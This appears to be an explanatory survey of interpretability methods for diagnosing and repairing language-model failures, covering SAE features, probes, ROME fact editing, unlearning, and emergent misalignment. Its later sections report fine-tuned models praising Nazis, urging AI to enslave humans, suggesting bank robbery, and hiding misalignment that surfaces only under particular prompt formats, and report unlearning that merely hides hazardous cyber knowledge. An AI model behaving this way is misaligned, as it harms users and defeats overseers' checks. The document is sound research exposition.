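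If this account is right, changing the harm features should also change the answer. The researchers had identified one such feature. Steering it up on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but steering it down on the right option did not reliably help. They suggest that several features may carry the harm signal, so lowering one leaves the others in place. They also found that the part of the activations that their dictionary does not capture interacts with the refusal feature. They have therefore explained the refusal side of the mechanism better than the harm side.

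A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, challenges another part of the account. A language model reads from left to right, so if the options come before the question, nothing it computes at an option can record whether that option is correct. The post reports that some Llama 3 models answer such prompts with over 90% accuracy, and that nearly the same attention heads contribute most to the answer whether the options come before or after the question. This suggests that a "correct answer" feature is not the main mechanism in those models. Claude may work differently, and the post acknowledges that models may use such a feature in some cases. If Haiku also relies on something else, the 93% figure is weaker evidence that it still had the right answer under harm pressure, but the steering result is unaffected.

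The diagnosis passes three of the six tests: reproduction, location and isolated change. Anthropic did not report what else changes when the refusal feature is steered down, and a permanent repair of this kind might weaken refusals the company wants to keep. For example, the feature seems to have a similar effect when Haiku declines to diagnose a user's symptoms and recommends a doctor. It is also unclear how the mechanism arose. The base model, which has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant, answers all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have brought out the behaviour, but it may have either created the mechanism or adapted an existing one.

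### A correlate that was not the cause

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that were more active when a model failed. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a standard sentence-completion task. In a typical example, John and Mary have gone to a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary". A program generated 300 such sentences, choosing the names, the place and one of eight objects at random. GPT-2 completed 239 correctly and failed on 61.

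For each sentence, the researchers recorded the values of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 of the 12-layer model. Feature 17,491 differed most between failures and successes. It averaged 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. In a public catalogue of features, a language model had labelled it as referring to cryptographic keys.

One of the eight objects was "the keys". The word may activate a concept from computer security, which would disrupt the part of the model that tracks who gave what to whom. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote down this explanation before testing it. But a plausible explanation is weak evidence, since researchers have found convincing explanations even in networks with random weights.

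The counts show how far the correlation goes. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was active in 42 failures and three successes, so it was simply marking the sentences about keys. The program had chosen the objects at random, which means that nothing else about those sentences differed systematically. The word "keys" must therefore cause most of the failures. But it could do so in two ways:

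- The word activates the feature, and the feature causes the failure.
- The word activates the feature, and separately causes the failure by another route.

In both cases the feature is active on the same sentences and predicts failure equally well, so more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, but an intervention can. If the feature causes the failure, ablating it should raise accuracy on the sentences about keys towards the 92.5% that GPT-2 achieves on the others. Otherwise, ablation should have little effect.

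Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature at every token. The number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two (6.7% to 4.4%), and accuracy on the other sentences did not change. The feature was correlated with the failure, but removing it did not fix the failure.

They say the result shows that the feature is not a sufficient cause. To test that, they would have to add the feature to sentences about books or drinks and see whether GPT-2 starts to fail on them.

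The ablation also doesn't rule out a more complicated role for the feature. Several features may each be able to cause the failure, or the error might arise before layer 8, where the researchers made their change. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been reasonable, since people often give the keys *to the* neighbour or *to the* driver, and the scoring counted any word other than the expected name as a failure.

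The researchers then generated sentences with five random seeds, including the original one, while keeping the model and the SAE the same. GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93.3% of the sentences about keys in every run, but feature 17,491 ranked first only with the original seed. Three other features ranked first in the other runs. The top ten features had almost equal scores in the original run, so small differences between samples could easily reorder them.

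The SAE also did not make the failures easier to predict. A simple classifier did as well with the 768 raw numbers in each activation as with the 100 best features. The features have names, which makes them easier to discuss, but the most prominent name led to the wrong explanation. The audit passes only the reproduction test, because the one specific cause proposed turned out to be wrong.

A feature whose name fits the answer may still not be its cause, and whether it is can depend on the question. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to name the colour of grass. Two features that seem to stand for "green" are active on the question. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The second feature mostly feeds into later features for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers ask for the code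 for green instead, inhibiting the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic tested whether looking at these later connections helps in general. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features within groups of three to five similar ones by how likely each was to change the answer. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 using the texts that activate the features most, and 0.381 when the later connections were added. The connections help somewhat in choosing which features to test, but not enough to replace the test.

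### Medical hazards that a probe could read

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied errors with higher stakes. They gave two language models 400 messages and notes about patients and asked whether any action was needed. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and that 256 did not. Steerling-8B, a model designed to make its internal concepts easy to inspect, caught 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 65.

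The researchers then trained probes to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using Qwen's activations. The best probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The data contain 144 × 256 = 36,864 such pairs, and the probe put about 36,200 of them in the right order.

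Basu and colleagues compare this with the 45% of hazards that Qwen reported and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two figures measure different things. On plain accuracy over all 400 cases, the probe scored 96% and Qwen's answers 70%, a gap of 26 points. The automatic scoring was also too strict, because it counted phrases such as "call your doctor" but not equivalent advice addressed to the care coordinator. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105.

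The probe may also have had an easier task than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which cases the physician had written would already have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) = 82.6\%$$

Some of the 98.2% could therefore reflect writing style. If so, the diagnostic tool would be relying on the same kind of shortcut as gender in the biographies.

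The team tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- **Concept steering.** Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts whose values a user can overwrite. The researchers changed the 20 most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- **SAE feature steering.** They trained an SAE on Qwen's activations at layer 14 and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases that Qwen had caught.
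- **Activation patching.** They subtracted Qwen's average activation on missed hazards from its average on caught ones, and added the difference at layer 22 while the model ran.
- **Separator vector steering.** They added a direction calculated in the same way at layer 23, where the probe had done best.

The table gives the main results. The counts for Steerling cover only the cases written by the physician.

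| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
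| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering broke more answers than it corrected, and steering random concepts worked about as well. The best of the main settings switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made Steerling miss more hazards if it relied on them. These concepts had almost the same average values in caught and missed cases (0.053 and 0.051), so they probably had little to do with the errors.

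SAE feature steering changed no answers, although 3,695 features had a statistically significant association with hazards. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) gives this some support, because it found that the effect of steering at one layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering at several layers reached the output. Basu and colleagues may also have chosen the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output, and choosing features by their association with hazardous messages could easily yield the first kind.

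The SAE was poor. The team trained it on only 62,662 activations, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, far more than the few an SAE is supposed to use. The intervention may also not have taken effect, since nothing changed even with random features. Passing activations through an imperfect SAE should change some answers, and a weak random direction changed 14 in a later experiment.

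Only the last two methods helped, and only at high strength. The separator vector corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but broke four correct detections, a net gain of 15. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the same strength. At strength 5, the separator vector gained a net 10 cases while a random direction lost six, so the direction probably matters. However, the researchers calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones. The counts also leave out false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, which could rise if steering makes the model recommend urgent action more often.

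Other studies have found the same mismatch between reading and steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that probes could separate invented names from real ones perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction barely changed whether the model made things up about them. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), another medical study, a probe's confidence about a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none changed the output as intended. It points out that a probe can pick up anything that correlates with its label, which was also the problem with feature 17,491.

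Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. A correlation is enough for this use if it holds for new patients. As a diagnosis, the study passes only the reproduction test. It gives reason to think that Qwen's activations contain information about hazards, but does not locate whatever keeps that information out of the answers.

### Hundreds of ordinary benchmark failures

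These studies used tasks with short answers that are easy to check. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures on four standard benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step work with software tools. They collected 926 failures from small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tool-use prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

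A long answer can go wrong in many places, so the researchers looked for the first wrong token. Four language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for a contrast token, an alternative at the same position that would have led toward a correct answer. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The contrast token was "and".

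They then asked what made the model prefer the wrong token. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers attributed the difference between the two logits to the words of the prompt and to activations inside the model:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{logit}_{\text{contrast}}, \qquad \text{relevance} \approx \text{activation} \times \text{gradient of } \Delta$$

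This resembles the attribution used to shortlist features, but it replaces the average value with zero and uses a modified gradient that handles the model's nonlinear steps better. Positive relevance indicates support for the wrong token, and negative relevance indicates support for the contrast token. The researchers kept only cases where Δ was above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the contrast token.

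Only about 196 of the 926 failures had a usable pair of tokens. The share was 20.8% for instruction following, 17.0% for tool use, 40.7% for mathematics and 19.6% for programming. On three of the benchmarks, the most common obstacle was that no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. On the programming benchmark, the first wrong token was more often the problem.

For the usable cases, two people judged whether the attributions explained the error. In most cases outside mathematics, attributions to the words of the prompt were enough to explain it. When the small model wrote its forbidden comma, the word "commas" in the instruction had little influence, whereas in a larger model it clearly weighed against writing one. On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. Some errors became clear only when the researchers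 traced relevance from layer to layer. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, because knowing which words influenced a digit does not show where the calculation went wrong. In one of these, the model continued 1.0175^20 ≈ 1.4 with a 0 instead of a 1.

In the first round of labelling, the annotators assigned a pattern to 18 of 21 instruction-following cases, 12 of 19 programming cases and 5 of 16 mathematics cases. If those proportions hold for all usable cases, attribution was informative for about 18%, 12% and 13% of the original failures respectively. These figures also depend on the judgement of the two annotators, who in that round agreed only 47% of the time on whether and how a programming case was explained. Agreement rose to 88% after they discussed the categories.

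The researchers also checked whether the highlighted words influenced the errors. In 60 failures, they masked the highest-ranked words of the prompt one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 words on average and worked in every case, while an ordinary gradient method took 3.7 words and failed in a few cases. The attributions therefore identify words that influenced the errors, though avoiding one wrong token does not guarantee a correct answer. The study passes the reproduction test but not the location test for most failures. Even where it explains an error, it usually identifies the prompt words that contributed to it, not the part of the model that processed them incorrectly.

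## Editing a stored fact in a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal tracing, a way to find the part of a language model responsible for a factual answer, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a way to change that part. If a model stores the location of the Space Needle in one place, a developer could find that place and write in a different city. Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A single edit usually changes the answer, but later work found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to make the edit.

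### Tracing a fact through the layers

Each layer of a model like GPT-2 has two parts, the attention heads and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's activation, which passes to the next layer. Causal tracing measures how much a correct answer depends on the activation at one token and one layer. It uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

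1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt with "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt describes, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run, then let the model finish.

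They repeat the third run for every token and layer. If restoring one activation brings back the answer "Seattle", that activation carries much of the information needed to produce it.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 of those points, at layer 15. Restoring what the MLPs had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers stopped helping, which suggests that their effect depends on the MLPs above them.

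Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

### Changing the weights

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. The list of numbers that enters the matrix is the key, and the list that comes out is the value. For the Space Needle, the key is whatever enters *W* at the last token of the name, averaged over texts with 50 different random beginnings. To find the new value, ROME searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris", say, without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". It then alters *W* so that the key *k* produces the new value *v*:

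$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the total disturbance to other entries. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regular structure to identify the edited layer.

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, that *W* is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and that *C* is the identity too. The key (1, 0) should now give (0, 2). The difference between the new value and the old one is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), so

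$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), as intended. It still maps (0, 1) to itself, because that key has no overlap with the edited one. But the similar key (0.9, 0.4), which the original matrix also mapped to itself, now gives (0, 2.2). If that key stood for another landmark in Seattle, the model might now place that landmark in Paris too. An edit can affect other entries because they all share the same few numbers, whereas Intel could change one cell in the Pentium's table without changing the others.

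Meng and colleagues therefore tested similar subjects too, using a data set they built called CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false statements to insert. The table gives results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for the edited statement and for paraphrases of it. The last column shows how often the old answer was still more probable for similar subjects, for which it was correct.

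| Method | Edited statement (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. After an edit that made Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model called him the inventor of the first vaccine, but the edit did not change the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan. Two other methods made the model place Millikan in medicine too. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with the limited form of fine-tuning and found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

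### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME's edits generalized best to paraphrases when made in the middle layers, where the average traces were also strong. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But agreement between two averages does not show that the trace of a particular fact identifies the best layer for editing it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. They scored every edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They scored every trace by the fraction of the lost probability that the restoration recovered. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%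 normally and 0.1% with noise, so a restoration that brought it back to 46.2% would score 0.5.

Tracing scores were mostly unrelated to edit success, though edits should have worked better at layers with high scores if the fact's location mattered. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. ROME's successor, MEMIT, changes many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. Edits with both methods worked even though many facts appeared to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range the methods edit. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

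There was little variation between facts for tracing to explain in that comparison, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2%. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy input as the traces. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than following the traces. The experiments covered two older models and short English prompts, so other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

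Hase and colleagues hypothesize that because each layer adds to a running total, a strong enough change at one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that tracing and editing serve different purposes. Researchers use tracing to find where information about a fact passes through the model, and editing to find where a change will best alter the answer. Coe's software workaround for the Pentium similarly corrected the quotients without changing the faulty cells. The traces may still be perfectly accurate, and Hase and colleagues credit them with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best. But if their suggestion is right, a successful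 edit doesn't confirm that the edited place held the fact, as many earlier studies had taken it to do.

Meng and colleagues could reply that their guess that the middle layers are interchangeable predicts some of this. If a fact can be stored in any of those layers, tracing the fact need not identify the best layer to edit. But the guess does not explain why edits at layers 1 and 25 succeeded.

Traces may also be less stable than a storage location should be. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording, so it is unclear which layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33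 in another, Dream. Both figures compare whole layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the high one does not contradict the fact-by-fact result.

A model may not store a fact in a single place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program for outside researchers, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person can still interpret them. The same neuron can also contribute to more than one fact. In a Llama model, one neuron contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Changing that neuron to correct one answer could spoil the other.

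### Implied facts and repeated edits

ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, whereas a person who learns that the Space Needle has moved to Paris will also stop listing it among Seattle's sights. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that tests of ROME should go beyond paraphrases. For example, if an edit changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. The paper concludes that what such edits alter looks more like brittle patterns of wording than factual knowledge.

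In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well editing corrects a model's wrong answers. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions and applied six editing methods to the ones that each of three models got wrong. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual tests, but their average success rate was 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the questions normally after a single edit. ROME corrected 58.5% of the answers, and FT-M, a fine-tuning method that does no tracing, corrected 61.1%.

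Two earlier testing practices explain most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer while scoring each later token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model has already been given "Wilhelm Conrad" when it is scored on "Röntgen". Testers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after it. One edited model correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as April 1st, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". In an experiment with Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the researchers let the model stop by itself. In some of these failures the model just repeated the right name, so the problem was when to stop, not the stored fact. With an instruction added to the prompt, the drop was smaller, from 78.3% to 55.6%.

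The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. With ROME, each of the three models got 0.1% of the corrections right and kept its earlier answers to fewer than 3% of unrelated questions. FT-M got 40.5% of the corrections right on average, but also changed most unrelated answers. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, left unrelated answers intact but got only about 2% of the corrections right. MEMIT did better when all 1,000 edits were made in one batch, though no method got 30% of the corrections right that way.

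The two-number example shows how one edit can damage another. Suppose a developer notices that (0.9, 0.4) now gives the wrong value and makes a second edit to restore it. The rows of the matrix become roughly (0.84, 0.37) and (0.33, 0.26). The key (0.9, 0.4) gives (0.9, 0.4) again, but (1, 0) now gives (0.84, 0.33) instead of the (0, 2) set by the first edit. The second edit also changes the output for (0, 1), which the first edit had not affected.

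Deletions can do similar harm. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) reports catastrophic side effects from deleting facts about popular entities.

### Newer methods

*AlphaEdit* (2024) is an attempt to prevent this interference. ROME's formula keeps the total disturbance to other keys small, but AlphaEdit requires the disturbance to be essentially zero for a chosen set of keys. It restricts each change to the null space of those keys, so the added matrix gives zero when multiplied by any of them.

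In the example, protecting (0.9, 0.4) means replacing the row (1, 0) in the added term with (1, −2.25), because 0.9 − 2.25 × 0.4 = 0. The edited matrix then has rows (0, 2.25) and (2, −3.5). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and leaves (0.9, 0.4) unchanged, as the developer wanted. But the unprotected key (0, 1) now gives (2.25, −3.5). With two numbers per key, an editor can protect only one direction. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so an editor can protect many facts at once, as long as the new fact's key is not a linear combination of the protected keys.

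AlphaEdit addresses damage to old answers. Its constraint does not make a model update other facts that should change as a result of an edit, and if the keys for those facts are protected, it keeps those facts from changing. Yang and colleagues did not include AlphaEdit among their six methods, so their results do not show how well it would do on ordinary questions.

In 2026, researchers still often describe locating the cause of a failure as the first step of repair. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) organizes more than 200 papers around that sequence. But researchers can edit a model without the first step. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME and other methods to change a model's moral judgements, and it applies ROME at a preset layer without any tracing.

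Judged as a diagnosis, a single ROME edit passes two of the six tests, reproduction and preservation. After many edits, it fails preservation too. The edit changes the model's answer, but possibly by overriding the stored fact from somewhere else in the model, so it does not pass the tests of location and isolated change.

### Hazardous knowledge that only seemed to be gone

Some developers want to remove knowledge instead of correcting it, such as knowledge that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Unlearning methods train an existing model to lose this knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Developers usually judge the result by the model's score on questions about the hazardous subject.

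According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a growing body of work shows that this kind of removal does not survive later training, because the methods change weights that the model's general abilities also use. One alternative is to decide where the knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train models that keep dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which an operator can switch off. The developer doesn't have to search for the knowledge afterwards, but has to plan for this separation during training.

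A model trained to forget something may score low on tests of that knowledge and still contain it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and compared each model's neurons with those of the original. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The same approach also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in other fine-tuned models.

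*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that 14 of 23 models still favoured the right answer on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A separate study, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), likewise found that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten information when it has not reliably done so. In the models where the knowledge remained, unlearning had removed the symptom that developers were measuring but not its internal cause.

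## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security holes, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

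*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts two control experiments that help identify the training cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not misbehave more widely. Neither did a model trained on the insecure answers when the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Training on insecure code therefore seems to cause broad misbehaviour mainly when the user did not ask for insecure code. The second control gave a less clear result in a later model, GPT-4.1, where 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the test questions were placed inside a similar classroom request.

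The researchers had chosen the bad data, so they knew where the fault came from, but they did not know what had changed inside the model to connect insecure code with praise for Nazis.

### Comparing the model before and after

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each resulting model misbehaved broadly. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

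Here the investigators had an advantage that most do not: a healthy version of the same model. They used it as follows.

1. They ran the models on 44 test prompts and recorded the average value of each of 2.1 million SAE features at GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and graded its answers. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
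4. They read the texts on which those ten were strongest.

The feature with the strongest effect had only the tenth-largest increase. In ordinary text it is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, put the reduction from this kind of steering at about 85%.

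Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate bad characters as well as good ones, because it learns from text by and about all sorts of people. In their account, a malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code without saying so. Strengthening that character therefore lowers the loss on every fine-tuning example, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Evidence from some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, supports this account. After training that rewarded bad answers, these models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their working.

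The toxic persona feature explains only part of the misbehaviour. Three of the next strongest features relate to sarcasm. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

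The toxic persona feature was also useful for detecting misalignment, because the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data. The misalignment score was still zero at that level, and became positive only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

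### Whether a few good examples are enough

The quickest repair was further fine-tuning, which did not use the feature. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on 140 examples of secure code, in 35 steps of four, and misalignment fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A developer might reasonably ask why anyone should look for the internal cause of a fault that so little training can undo.

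Such a recovery can depend on accidental properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. Training on 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return even when they went back to the bad advice. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. OpenAI's secure code may not have had this problem, but the experiment shows that a repair can look more thorough than it is.

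Dubiński and colleagues found that training on good examples can also hide the fault. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model almost never misbehaved on the usual questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code it was trained on, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

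That rate is low, but it was much higher when the two kinds of data were mixed instead of used one after the other. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of the same questions in the Python format. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment of this kind. The early rise in OpenAI's toxic persona feature, also at 5%, may therefore have reflected a real fault that the standard questions missed.

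### Comparing good and bad answers from one model

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could grade it, and only a short fine-tuning run separated the two versions they compared. Many developers have only the faulty model, with no earlier version to compare it with. Also, a feature that increases a lot during fine-tuning may have little to do with the fault. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found no correlation between how much a feature had increased and how strongly it affected misalignment.

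OpenAI's later method, from Dupre la Tour and Mossing, needs only the faulty model to choose its suspects. They collected prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, took one answer of each kind for every prompt, and subtracted each feature's attribution for the good answer from its attribution for the bad one:

$$\text{difference} = (\text{gradient}_{\text{bad}} - \text{gradient}_{\text{good}}) \times (\text{average value} - \text{actual value})$$

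They calculate this over the words of the prompt, before either answer begins, so the feature has the same actual value for both answers and only the gradients differ. Suppose that value is 3.0 and the average over ordinary text is 0.5. If the gradient is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, the difference is (−0.2 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 3.0) = 0.75. Ablating the feature should then divide the odds of the bad answer against the good one by e^0.75, or about 2.1. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the bad one's share would fall from 50% to about 32%.

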